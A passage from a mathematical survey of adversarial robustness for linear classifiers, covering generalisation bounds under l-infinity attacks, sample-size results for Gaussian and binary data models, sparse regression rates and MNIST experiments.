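An attack can change the gap in the error rate even though its effect cancels in the gap between average margins. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 1.5 on every training example, and a margin of 0.5 on half of new examples and 1.5 on the other half. The average margins differ by 0.5, and without an attack the classifier makes no errors on either set. If ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the attack lowers every margin by 1. The average margins still differ by 0.5, but half of the new examples now have a margin of −0.5 and are misclassified, while every training example is still classified correctly. The gap in the error rate therefore rises from 0 to 50 percentage points.

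Real networks show a change in the same direction. The adversarially trained VGG-19 of Xiao and colleagues had a generalisation gap of 58.90 points under attack and 26.34 points on unaltered images. This is only an analogy, because an attack on a network does not subtract the same amount from every margin.

For linear classifiers, the question is how much the complexity of the loss class can grow when the attacker shifts the threshold by an amount that depends on the weight vector w.

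### A bound for the ramp loss

We write b for ε‖w‖₁ and M for W·max‖xᵢ‖_q, the largest margin that any classifier in the class can have on the training sample without an attack. The ramp loss on example i is φ(yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − b). If b ≥ M, no robust margin is positive and every loss is 1, so we can replace b with min(b, M) without changing any of the losses.

After this replacement, b lies between 0 and β, the smaller of εW d^(1/q) and M. Now let w and b vary independently, which only enlarges the class. The supremum splits into a part for w, which gives Rad_std, and a part for b, which gives β times half the mean of |Σσᵢ|/n. With the contraction inequality,

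Rad(loss class) ≤ (1/γ)·(Rad_std + β·E|Σσᵢ|/(2n)).

This bound is the same as the earlier one when β = εW d^(1/q), but it has no factor of d^(1/q) when β = M. For p = 2 and inputs of length at most r, M = Wr, and the right-hand side is at most 1.5Wr/(γ√n), compared with Wr/(γ√n) without an attack. An ℓ∞ attack therefore raises this upper bound by at most half, in any dimension and at any ε.

The added term still contains M/γ, which can be large. A grid of values for b replaces it with a logarithm, in three steps.

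1. Let the grid consist of 0, γ/√n, 2γ/√n and so on, up to the last value below M. It has N = ⌈M√n/γ⌉ values. Rounding b down to the grid changes each margin by less than γ/√n and each loss by less than 1/√n, so it changes the average signed loss by less than 1/√n. If b is at least M, every loss is 1, as it is for the zero vector with b = 0, so the grid covers this case too.
2. For one fixed grid value, the loss is a function of the ordinary margin with Lipschitz constant 1/γ. By the contraction inequality, the complexity of this smaller class is at most Rad_std/γ.
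3. The learner can choose the grid value after seeing the signs. Let Z_k be the largest value of (1/n)Σσᵢ·(loss on example i) for the k-th grid value. Reversing one sign changes Z_k by at most 2/n. By the estimate behind McDiarmid's inequality, E[e^(λ(Z_k − E Z_k))] ≤ e^(λ²/(2n)) for every λ > 0. The calculation that gave the standard bound for p = 1 then shows that the expected maximum of the N values Z_k is at most Rad_std/γ + √(2 ln N/n).

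Together,

Rad(loss class) ≤ Rad_std/γ + √(2 ln N/n) + 1/√n, with N = ⌈W·max‖xᵢ‖_q·√n/γ⌉.

The two added terms do not contain ε, and the dimension can affect them only through the logarithm of the data's norm. So the power of d in the generalisation bound comes from applying the contraction inequality directly to the robust margins. Those margins can be far below zero, where the ramp loss is flat, but the bound from the inequality still depends on that whole range.

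With p = 2, W = 1, inputs of length 1, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the standard part of the bound, Wr/(γ√n), is 0.10. Contraction of the robust margins adds 0.11 for d = 784 and 4.0 for d = 1,000,000. Capping b at M adds 0.040 in both cases, and the grid adds 0.047. The grid does better when the ramp is narrow. For n = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.01, the standard part is again 0.10, the cap adds 0.040 and the grid adds only 0.006.

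For dense images, these improvements often make no difference. With 784 pixels, inputs of length 8.4, n = 1,000 and γ = 1, the original attack term is 0.035, while the grid adds 0.137. Capping b at M helps only if ε d^(1/q) exceeds the largest ‖xᵢ‖_q, that is, when ε is larger than a typical coordinate of the longest input. T can exceed the standard complexity under roughly the same condition, so the cap starts to help at about the point where the dimension factor would otherwise dominate the bound.

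The argument needs a bounded loss. With the hinge loss and all inputs equal to zero, every example has loss 1 + ε‖w‖₁, so the generalisation gap is zero for every w, but the complexity of this loss class is exactly T.

### The VC-dimension under attack

The VC-dimension measures the same worst-case gap without using norms. A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a set of k points if it can produce all 2^k patterns of answers on them, and its VC-dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Linear classifiers have VC-dimension d without an intercept and d + 1 with one.

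In the robust version of VC-dimension, the points are labelled examples, and each is marked by whether the classifier stays correct under the worst attack. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had posed the open problem of finding robust guarantees that hold for every data distribution. Daniel Cullina, Arjun Bhagoji and Prateek Mittal partly answered it in 2018 by showing that an attack does not raise the VC-dimension of linear classifiers when the norm of the change to each input is limited.

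A short argument proves this for classifiers without an intercept. Take any d + 1 labelled examples and let zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. Since d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, there are numbers aᵢ, not all zero, with Σaᵢzᵢ = 0. Reverse all their signs if necessary, so that Σaᵢ ≥ 0. At least one aᵢ is then positive. The robust margins gᵢ = ⟨w,zᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ satisfy

Σaᵢgᵢ = −ε‖w‖₁·Σaᵢ ≤ 0.

Suppose some w were robustly correct on exactly those examples with aᵢ > 0. Then gᵢ would be positive where aᵢ is positive, and at most 0 where aᵢ is negative. No term aᵢgᵢ would be negative and at least one would be positive, so the sum would be positive, a contradiction. No w produces this pattern, so no set of d + 1 examples can be shattered.

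In one dimension, for instance, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3 satisfy 3z₁ − 2z₂ = 0, and no classifier can be robustly correct on z₁ and wrong on z₂. An intercept gives each zᵢ one more coordinate, which the attacker cannot change, and the dimension is then at most d + 1. The proof assumes only that the deduction is nonnegative and the same for every example, so it also covers ℓr attacks, but not attacks whose strength depends on the input.

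By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC-dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns on n ≥ d examples. The complexity of its errors is then at most √(2d ln(en/d)/n), by the same maximum calculation as before. For 784 pixels and n = 60,000, the term 2·Rad in the generalisation bound is 0.75. For 56 × 56 images and the same n, it is 1.29, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. These numbers are the same with and without an attack, and do not depend on ε, W, p or γ.

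For p = ∞, the attack term in the lower bound for margins grows in proportion to d, so n must grow as d² to keep it constant. By the VC bound, n need only grow as d, up to a logarithmic factor, to keep the gap in the robust error rate constant. The faster growth for p > 2 therefore cannot describe how the error rate generalises.

The VC bound is an upper bound that grows with d even without an attack, so it does not show whether an attack makes the gap larger for a particular data distribution or trained classifier. It also does not use the margin. A norm-based bound can be small when d is much larger than n, where the VC bound is useless with or without an attack. The VC approach can also be hard to apply to other classes. Xiao and colleagues point out that Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal gave no way to compute the adversarial VC-dimension of neural networks.

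### Published bounds for the adversarial loss class

Several later papers bound the complexity of the adversarial loss directly. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, replace the attacker's infinite set of changes with a finite grid, fine enough for the loss to vary little between neighbouring points. They then add to the training set a copy of each example altered by each change in the grid. The covering number of the adversarial loss class is at most that of the ordinary loss class on this enlarged set. The method applies to many models and attacks, including rotations of an image, provided the loss changes smoothly enough with the attacker's choice.

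For linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack, however, their bound grows roughly as d. One factor of √d comes from converting the ℓ∞ radius into an ℓ2 length, and the other from the size of the grid, which has one direction for each coordinate. If each class's weights have ℓ1 norm at most A, the grid term in their bound is (12εAn/γ)^d. For d = 784, ε = 0.1, A = 28, n = 60,000 and γ = 1, this is about two million to the power 784, and the square root of its logarithm is 107.

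Mustafa and colleagues explain that earlier analyses of linear classifiers avoid this second factor because they compute the effect of the attack exactly. The ramp loss derivation above also does this, so it needs a grid only for the single number b, which adds just a logarithm to the bound. The bound of Mustafa and colleagues includes the second factor, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of classes K, while that of Yin and colleagues grows as K^1.5.

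Two papers on deep networks include a linear classifier as the case of one layer. In the 2026 paper by Xiao and colleagues, the upper bound for a one-layer network with bounded Frobenius norm grows as d under an ℓ∞ attack if the largest pixel value stays fixed. One factor of √d again comes from the change of norm. The other comes from the number of weights, because the proof covers the space of all weight matrices. The proof assumes two or more layers, but the step that uses this assumption also holds for one.

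*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) removes the dependence on the number of weights, apart from logarithms. It uses a cover that works for every altered input at once, whichever one the attacker picks. For a single layer, the bound is proportional to A·B̃/√n, where A limits the ℓ1 norm of w and B̃ is the largest ℓ2 length of an altered input. Under an ℓ∞ attack, B̃ can be as large as B + ε√d, where B is the largest length of an unaltered input. The factor √d therefore remains even when ‖w‖₁ ≤ A, a case where the exact analysis has no such factor. The bound pairs the ℓ1 norm of the weights with the ℓ2 norm of the inputs, rather than with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the dual of ℓ1.

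The table shows how the attack's contribution to each bound on the loss class grows with d for a linear classifier, ignoring logarithms.

| Bound | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction of the robust margins | √d | none |
| Mustafa and colleagues | d | d |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | d | √d |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | d | √d |
| Ramp loss with a grid for b | none | none |

The general methods are looser here because they do not use the formula for the worst attack, which is unavailable for deep networks. They all give upper bounds, so the growth of these bounds with d does not show that the loss class becomes more complex.

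The 2026 paper also has a lower bound. Its proof takes the activation function to be the identity and lets every layer after the first multiply a single number by a constant, so the network reduces to a linear classifier. Xiao and colleagues then apply the known lower bound for linear classifiers. They describe the resulting dependence on ε as unavoidable, but this lower bound also concerns margins.

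The 2024 paper concludes that "the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical", because its robust bound differs from the standard one only in replacing B with B̃. For linear classifiers, this agrees with the comparison for dense data. When coordinates have typical size b, B is b√d and B̃ is at most 1 + ε/b times as large. If B stays fixed while d grows, however, B̃ can grow as √d. The paper treats this as a minor effect that rescaling the norms can reduce.

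### The cost in training margins

Even if the attack did not increase the complexity of the loss class, the bound on the robust error would still be worse than the bound on the ordinary error. The bound also contains the average training loss, and the attack reduces every training margin by ε‖w‖₁. Keeping that loss low requires a narrower ramp, which increases the complexity term because the standard complexity is divided by the ramp's width.

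For example, in the dense data set used earlier to compare ℓ1 and ℓ2 constraints, the attack lowers the equal-weight classifier's average margin by 2.8, and the ramp has a width of 1.5. Without the attack, the ramp can widen by 2.8, to 4.3, with no more examples below it. For ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the complexity term 2·Rad/γ is then 0.039. Narrowing the ramp to 1.5 raises the term to 0.112, and adding the attack's contribution to the complexity raises it to 0.118. More than nine-tenths of the increase therefore comes from the smaller margins.

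In the multiclass bound of Yin and colleagues, too, a classifier with large differences between its weight vectors needs correspondingly larger ordinary margins to keep its training term small.

Deducting ε‖w‖₁ from the margin also affects the learning problem, whatever the generalisation gap. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) uses this in a proof. For the distribution it studies, a linear classifier learned from too few examples has an ordinary margin below ε‖w‖₁ on a large share of new inputs. The attack makes the classifier misclassify all of these inputs, so its robust error is close to one half or higher.

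In deep networks, smaller margins seem to contribute less than larger weight norms to poor generalisation after adversarial training. In their 2026 paper, Xiao and colleagues compared the margins of the 1%, 3% and 5% of training examples closest to an error. These margins were smaller after adversarial training than after ordinary training in every case, but they considered the contribution to poor generalisation modest. The product of the weight norms, which their bound divides by the margin, was much larger after adversarial training. They suggest that networks with small weights cannot fit the attacked training examples, though they did not test this at scale. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, reduced the norms and improved generalisation, but it also worsened the fit to the training set. With a weight decay of 0.01, training failed completely.

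## Sample sizes for specific data distributions

The bounds so far hold for every data distribution, so the increase in sample size they allow for may never occur on real data. For a fixed distribution, we can compare how many examples any learning method needs with and without an attack. If the number is higher with the attack, then the attack does increase the amount of data needed, though only for that distribution.

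### The two-Gaussian model

In the two-Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σz.

Here θ is the mean of the positive class, z has d independent standard Gaussian entries, and σ sets the amount of noise. The robust margin of a weight vector w under an ℓ∞ attack is then Gaussian, with mean ⟨w,θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. Its robust error, the chance that this margin is negative, is

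Φ̄((⟨w,θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂)),

where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t.

The best w maximises the fraction. When ‖w‖₂ = 1, this is the same maximisation that gives the exact formula for the adversarial complexity, with θ in place of u and ε in place of v. The best weights therefore come from soft thresholding, wⱼ = sgn(θⱼ)(|θⱼ| − ε)₊ up to scale, and the smallest error is Φ̄(‖(|θ| − ε)₊‖₂/σ).

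Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that no classifier of any kind does better. The attacker can shift every positive example by −m and every negative one by +m, where mⱼ is θⱼ clipped to [−ε, ε]. The classes then become two Gaussians with means ±(θ − m), and the best classifier for them has exactly this error rate.

Two classification problems with the same ordinary error can have very different robust errors. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) compare a mean with all d entries equal to 6/√d and a mean with a single nonzero entry of 6. With σ = 1, the best ordinary error is about one in a billion for both. An attack with ε = 6/√d cancels the first mean, so no classifier can beat random guessing. With the second mean, the best robust error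 under the same attack is about four in a billion for d = 784.

### One example against about √d

Schmidt and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, set ‖θ‖₂ = √d, so that a typical coordinate of θ has size 1, and let σ be at most a small constant times d^(1/4). Their classifier is the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. They prove three results:

- Without an attack, one example is enough. If σ ≤ d^(1/4)/(5√ln(1/β)), the classifier w = y₁x₁ has error at most β with high probability.
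- Under an attack, about √d examples are enough. If σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 and ε lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the average of n ≥ 64ε²√d examples has robust error at most 1% with high probability. For smaller ε, one example still suffices.
- No method can do with far fewer. If θ is itself drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln d), every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

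A classifier that always outputs +1 has robust error 1/2, so training examples barely help when there are fewer of them than the last threshold. When σ is a constant times d^(1/4), this threshold is of order ε²√d/ln d. Yin and colleagues summarise these results as a constant number of examples for standard learning and Θ(√d) for robust learning, which leaves out the logarithm.

The proof of the lower bound uses the posterior distribution of θ after n examples. This distribution is Gaussian, and its mean μ is n/(σ² + n) times the average of the yᵢxᵢ. Given these examples, a new positive example is Gaussian with mean μ, and a new negative one is Gaussian with mean −μ and the same covariance. If no entry of μ exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. The two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is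 wrong half the time. Over the random draw of θ and the n examples, μ has the distribution of κv, where v is standard Gaussian and κ² = n/(σ² + n). The condition on n makes κ small enough that all d entries of μ are below ε in absolute value with probability at least 1 − 1/d.

The attacker in this proof needs only one fixed change per class and does not have to know which classifier the learner chose.

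A classifier learned from one example can have high ordinary accuracy but almost no accuracy under attack. Suppose d = 1,000,000, σ = 20 and ε = 0.25, with θ drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and every w scaled to ‖w‖₂ = 1. The classifier learned from one example has an average margin of about 50 on new inputs. The noise in the margin has standard deviation 20, so the ordinary error is about 0.6%. But because the weights are spread over all the coordinates, ‖w‖₁ is about 800. The attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, or about 200, so nearly every new input is misclassified.

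More examples turn w towards θ but do not reduce this loss of 200. The average margin rises to 156 with 10 examples and 243 with 25, and it first exceeds 200 at n = 17. If d grows 16-fold and σ, which scales as d^(1/4), doubles, the number of examples needed for the average margin to exceed the loss rises to 67, about four times as many.

### The exact number of examples

Bhagoji and colleagues go further and find the smallest robust error that any method can reach in this problem, averaged over θ. After n examples, the learner faces a two-Gaussian problem with known mean μ, so the best method is to soft-threshold μ by ε. In the notation above, the smallest expected error is

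E Φ̄(‖(κ|v| − ε)₊‖₂/σ).

Strictly, σ² should be multiplied by 1 + 1/(σ² + n), because the learner remains slightly uncertain about θ. The proof by Bhagoji and colleagues omits this factor, which changes σ by about 0.1% here. The next table applies the formula to the example above.

| n | Ordinary error of the average | Robust error of the average | Smallest possible robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
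| 1 | 0.6% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 100% | 41% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 98% | 7% |
| 25 | below 0.001% | 1.6% | below 0.001% |

In this example, the attack raises the number of examples needed by considerably more than the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues implies. Their threshold ε²σ²/(8 ln d) is 0.23 here, less than one example. The intermediate step of their proof, before simplification, gives a lower bound of 29% at n = 1 and practically zero at n = 4. This bound counts only the cases where the attacker can erase μ completely, not those where a faint signal remains.

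Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of ln d. Bhagoji and colleagues state that the exact formula removes this gap but do not work out where the threshold lies. To find it for fixed ε and σ proportional to d^(1/4), set n = Kε²σ²/ln d, where K is a constant. Up to logarithms, about d^(1−1/(2K)) coordinates then remain nonzero after soft thresholding, and the sum of their squares divided by σ² is about d^(1/2−1/(2K)). As d grows, this ratio tends to 0 for K < 1 and to infinity for K > 1, so the smallest possible error tends to 1/2 in the first case and to 0 in the second.

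The logarithm in the lower bound therefore cannot be removed when θ is Gaussian. The plain average needs about 0.64ε²σ² examples when ε is small, and soft thresholding reduces this number by a factor of order ln d by concentrating the weight on coordinates where the evidence happens to be strong.

### Why the complexity bounds miss this gap

In the same example, the inputs have length r ≈ 20,000. The classifier in the direction of θ has an average margin of 1,000 without an attack and 800 with one. Ramp losses of these widths keep its average loss near 1%. For the class ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the complexity terms in the bounds on the error rate are:

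| | Standard term 2r/(γ√n) | Attack term 2T/γ | Examples needed for a total of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, γ = 1,000 | 40/√n | 0 | 160,000 |
| Attack, γ = 800 | 50/√n | 0.25/√n | about 250,000 |

Both bounds require a number of examples proportional to σ², which grows as √d. After division by the margin, the attack term is only of order ε/√n, because the margin also grows as √d and cancels the term's factor of √d. Schmidt and colleagues make a similar comparison with margin bounds and state that these already require order d^(1/4) examples without an attack. But their formula squares the ratio of the data vectors' length to the margin, which is d^(3/4)/√d = d^(1/4), so it gives order √d.

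The dimension factor in the adversarial complexity therefore does not explain why ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs √d. The difference exists because ordinary learning does far better than its uniform bound. After one example, the learned classifier has a margin of about 20,000 on its training input and about 50 on new ones. A uniform bound has to allow for this whole drop, but the ordinary error depends only on how large 50 is compared with the noise of 20. Under attack, the margin on new inputs also has to exceed the ε‖w‖₁ that the attack subtracts, which is proportional to √d for dense weights.

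The VC-dimension bound does not show the gap either, because it gives the same sample size, proportional to d, with or without an attack.

### Binary data and unlabelled data

The number of examples needed also depends on the type of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues study a second distribution, in which all entries of x and θ are ±1 and each xⱼ equals yθⱼ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is a constant times d^(−1/4). One example again gives an ordinary error of at most 1%. For ε < 3τ, linear classifiers need at least on the order of ε²d/ln d examples to get a robust error clearly below 1/2. This is √d/ln d when ε is of the same order as τ. For ε > 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, even with unlimited data.

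A slightly nonlinear classifier does not need the extra samples. If it first rounds each entry to +1 or −1, an attack with ε < 1 has no effect because it cannot change the sign of any entry. One example is then enough for a robust error of 1%. In the Gaussian model, however, the lower bound also applies to nonlinear methods.

Experiments with convolutional networks were consistent with this difference. Adding a thresholding layer reduced the number of examples needed for robust training on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

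The additional examples need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust risk into ordinary accuracy and the stability of predictions under attack, which can be estimated without labels. In the Gaussian example above, the classifier learned from one labelled input is right on 99.4% of new ones. It could label the next 24 inputs almost without error, and their average would then be nearly as good as one from 25 labelled examples.

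### Rates when n is much larger than d

Dan and colleagues ask how fast the robust error approaches the best possible value, Φ̄(S) with S = ‖(|θ| − ε)₊‖₂/σ. Their theorems also cover other attack norms and unknown correlations between the coordinates. The difference between a classifier's robust error and Φ̄(S) is its excess error. For the best method and the hardest distribution with a given S, the excess error is of order

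e^(−S²/2) · d/n,

apart from a factor of S in the upper bound and lower-order terms in the exponent of the lower bound. The theorems assume that S stays above some positive constant, since otherwise no classifier is much better than guessing.

The lower bound comes from a reduction to ordinary classification. Any ordinary two-Gaussian problem with means ±θ′ can be turned into a robust one by moving each nonzero entry of θ′ away from zero by ε. The attacker can then move the means back to ±θ′, so a robust classifier for the new problem must also solve the original one. The excess error is therefore at least as large as in ordinary classification with the same S. The ordinary rate is also of order e^(−S²/2)·d/n, so at equal S the attack adds no power of d.

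For a fixed θ, the attack does matter because it reduces S, which would be ‖θ‖₂/σ without an attack. For an ℓ2 attack with σ = 1, the rate with the attack is about e^(ε‖θ‖₂ − ε²/2) times the rate without it. The general exponent appears in the paper with the opposite sign. If ‖θ‖₂ = 5, an attack with ε = 0.2 makes the excess error about 2.7 times as large, and one with ε = 1 makes it about 90 times as large.

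The method that attains the rate estimates the mean and the covariance matrix, then soft-thresholds the mean or applies the equivalent step for other attacks. The theorem requires the covariance estimate to be accurate, and the method has to invert it, which is impossible when n is smaller than d. These rates therefore do not apply to the range between one and √d examples that Schmidt and colleagues studied.

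With many examples, the plain average is no longer good enough. Dan and colleagues simulated a 50-dimensional problem with ε = 0.1, σ = 1 and a mean θ with one entry of 1.1 and 49 entries of 0.1. The best weights use only the first coordinate and have a robust error of 15.9%. The plain average converges to the direction of θ, which has a robust error of 19.9%, so its excess error levels off at about four percentage points. In the simulation, the average's excess error stayed above zero, while the new method's kept falling.

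### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, under ℓ∞ attacks, additional training examples can increase the difference between robust and ordinary training, measured on unperturbed test data. They show this for both the Gaussian and the binary distribution.

A single coordinate of the Gaussian model shows how this happens. Suppose training maximises the average margin on the sample over weights between −1 and 1. Let a be the sample average of yᵢxᵢⱼ. Ordinary training sets wⱼ to the sign of a. Robust training does the same if |a| > ε and sets wⱼ = 0 otherwise. For θⱼ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the table gives the difference between the two methods' average margins on new unperturbed data, as a share of the largest possible average margin, 0.2.

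| n | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 6% | 38% |
| 100 | 11% | 80% |
| 400 | 2% | 98% |

With few examples, both methods mostly fit noise and do about equally badly. When ε is smaller than θⱼ, the gap between them first widens and then closes, because the feature is strong enough that robust training keeps it once there is enough data. When ε is larger than θⱼ, the gap keeps growing, because with more data robust training more reliably discards a feature that is useful without an attack.

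More data can lower the robust classifier's accuracy on unperturbed inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) investigates this possibility. In the example with ε = 0.3, the average margin of the robust weights rises from 15% of its maximum at n = 1 to 30% at n = 25, then falls to 16% at n = 100 and 2% at n = 400. The margin falls because the robust classifier discards a feature that would hurt it under attack.

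The two goals can conflict even when the attack does not change the best direction for w. With an ℓ2 attack and equal noise in every coordinate, the best w points along θ for every ε. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that, if one class is more common, no classifier minimises both the ordinary and the robust error. The attack brings the classes closer together, so the best decision threshold moves further towards the rarer class.

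### Sparse linear regression

The Gaussian rates above grow with d because θ can be dense. In sparse linear regression, the output is yᵢ = ⟨w\*,xᵢ⟩ + ξᵢ, where the noise ξᵢ has standard deviation σ and w\* has s nonzero entries. Several papers study the prediction error of the weights ŵ that minimise the robust squared loss under an ℓ∞ attack. This error is the average of ⟨ŵ − w\*,xᵢ⟩² over the unperturbed training inputs.

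The size of ε in training determines how well the method ignores noise. Ribeiro and colleagues require ε to exceed three times maxⱼ|Σξᵢxᵢⱼ| divided by Σ|ξᵢ|. If the noise is Gaussian and no input entry exceeds 1 in absolute value, an ε of about 5.3√(ln(2d)/n) is enough with high probability. Comparing the robust training loss at ŵ with its value at w\* then bounds the prediction error by a constant times

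σ‖w\*‖₁ √(ln d/n),

provided that ε‖w\*‖₁ is smaller than the average |ξᵢ|. If the nonzero entries of w\* have ordinary size, ‖w\*‖₁ is proportional to s, and the required n grows as s² ln d. This argument assumes nothing about correlations between the features.

A faster rate requires features that are not too strongly correlated. In *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, Xie and Huo (2024) prove that robust training reaches a prediction error of order s ln d/n under a restricted eigenvalue condition. Roughly, this condition requires any change Δ in the weights that falls mostly on s coordinates to alter the predictions by at least a constant times ‖Δ‖₂. The ℓ1 norm of such a change is at most a constant times √s‖Δ‖₂, and therefore at most a constant times √s times the square root of the prediction error. Using this bound in place of ‖w\*‖₁ in the comparison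 of losses gives the faster rate. No method can improve on this rate for all s-sparse vectors by more than a logarithmic factor.

For s = 16, increasing d from 784 to 3,136 raises s ln d by only 21%, whereas the Gaussian rate d/n would require four times as many examples. As with the ℓ1 constraint, this gain depends on w\* being sparse.

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) obtains the same two rates in n, 1/n under a restricted eigenvalue condition and 1/√n without it. In its simulations, the error fell as 1/n with ten independent features and as 1/√n with two correlated features. Both simulations have too few features to test the dependence on d.

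Robust training can also identify which weights are zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that ℓ∞ attacks produce sparse solutions in linear regression, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) extends the analysis to generalised linear models, including logistic regression.

These regression rates apply to unperturbed inputs when ε shrinks as n grows. For d = 784, the value 5.3√(ln(2d)/n) is 0.14 at n = 10,000 and 0.014 at n = 1,000,000. If ε stays fixed, the ℓ1 penalty inside the robust loss does not shrink with more data, and ŵ may not approach w\*.

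## Experiments with linear classifiers

The bounds cover every classifier in a class, so Yin and colleagues used MNIST to test whether two predictions hold for the classifier that training selects. The predictions were that an ℓ1 penalty narrows the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy, and that the gap widens with the number of pixels. Both held, but neither result isolates the dimension factor. Tsilivis and colleagues found in simulations that the training algorithm can change the gap even without an explicit penalty.

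### An ℓ1 penalty on MNIST

In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a ten-class linear classifier on the robust cross-entropy loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the true class. Each run used only 1,000 randomly chosen training images, to make the gap easier to see, and they did 10 runs with fresh images for each pair of ε and λ. Training alternated between a gradient step on a small batch and an attack on that batch. They computed the attacks from the formula for linear classifiers, so a weak search for adversarial examples cannot have made the results look better.

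The plot in Yin and colleagues' slides shows the gap for λ = 0, 0.001 and 0.002 and for ε between 0 and 0.03, on a scale from 5 to 35 percentage points. The gap fell as λ rose.

The gap can shrink without the classifier making fewer errors on new images. For example, if robust accuracy starts at 100% in training and 70% in testing, the gap falls from 30 points to 20 whether accuracy changes to 100% and 80% or to 88% and 68%. The plot shows only the gap, so it is consistent with both.

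A large enough penalty removes the gap by setting all weights to zero. Every class then gets probability 1/10, and the loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 with or without an attack. If the weight of class k on pixel j moves slightly away from zero, and the ten classes are equally common, the unattacked loss changes at a rate of 0.09 times the difference between the pixel's average in class k and its average in the other classes. This rate is at most 0.09 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Because the loss is convex, no set of weights can lower the loss by more than it raises the penalty when λ exceeds 0.09. An attack can only increase the loss of nonzero weights, so the best classifier still has all weights equal to zero. It gives every image the same label and is right about 10% of the time on both training and test images.

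The values 0.001 and 0.002 are far below this limit, so the classifiers in the experiment were not trivial. But a penalty can lower the training accuracy long before it sets every weight to zero.

The penalty limits the norm, as the theory assumes. If training reaches the minimum, the trained weights cannot have a higher penalised loss than zero weights, so their absolute values add up to at most (ln 10)/λ. This bound is about 2,300 for λ = 0.001 and 1,150 for λ = 0.002.

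A smaller ℓ1 norm lowers the standard complexity as well as the attack term, and the standard complexity is much larger in this experiment. For two classes, 784 pixels with values up to 1, and ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, the standard bound is 3.8W/√n, while the attack term at ε = 0.03 is only about 0.012W/√n. An ℓ1 penalty should therefore narrow the gap even without an attack. To show that the penalty helps especially against attacks, one would have to compare how much it narrows the gap at ε = 0 and at larger ε, which Yin and colleagues do not discuss.

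The attack also adds little to the complexity when λ = 0. For p = 2 and pixels with a root mean square of 0.3, the increase is at most 7% at ε = 0.03, by the earlier comparison of T with the standard complexity. A larger effect of ε on the gap would have to come mostly from the attack lowering the margins, which it does by ε‖w‖₁ on new images too.

### Larger images

The second experiment set λ = 0 and compared three versions of MNIST. The original images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. For the small version, with d = 196, Yin and colleagues replaced each 2 × 2 patch with one pixel whose value is the square root of the sum of the four squares. For the large version, with d = 3,136, they replaced each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 patch of pixels of value a/2. All three versions of an image have the same ℓ2 norm, which they considered necessary for a fair comparison. The gap increased with d over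 a range of ε from 0 to 0.015.

The theorem predicts this kind of growth, since the attack term for p = 2 doubles whenever d quadruples. But classifying the large images is equivalent to the original problem with twice the attack radius.

To see this, let v be a weight vector for the large images, with four weights v_j1, …, v_j4 on the copies of pixel j. Define

wⱼ = (v_j1 + v_j2 + v_j3 + v_j4)/2.

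Each copy has value xⱼ/2, so v gives the large image the score ⟨w,x⟩, exactly the score that w gives the original. The attack subtracts ε‖v‖₁, and by the triangle inequality

‖v‖₁ ≥ Σⱼ |v_j1 + v_j2 + v_j3 + v_j4| = 2‖w‖₁.

Hence no classifier on the large images has a robust margin above y⟨w,x⟩ − 2ε‖w‖₁. The margin equals this bound when no two weights in the same patch have opposite signs, for example when all four equal wⱼ/2. The best classifier on the large images at radius ε therefore has the same robust margins as the best classifier on the original images at radius 2ε. With equal weights, ‖v‖₂ = ‖w‖₂, so the ℓ2 constraint is also the same. For ten classes, the same argument applies to the differences between the classes' weight vectors.

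If gradient descent starts from zero weights, training follows the same path in both problems. The four copies of a pixel have the same value, so their weights get the same updates and stay equal. The loss gradient for each copy's weight is half the gradient for wⱼ in the original problem with radius 2ε. Adding the four weight changes and halving the sum gives exactly one step of ordinary gradient descent on wⱼ. With the same batches and step size, training on large images at ε = 0.0075 produces the same classifier as training on the originals at ε = 0.015. Other starting weights can make the classifiers differ slightly.

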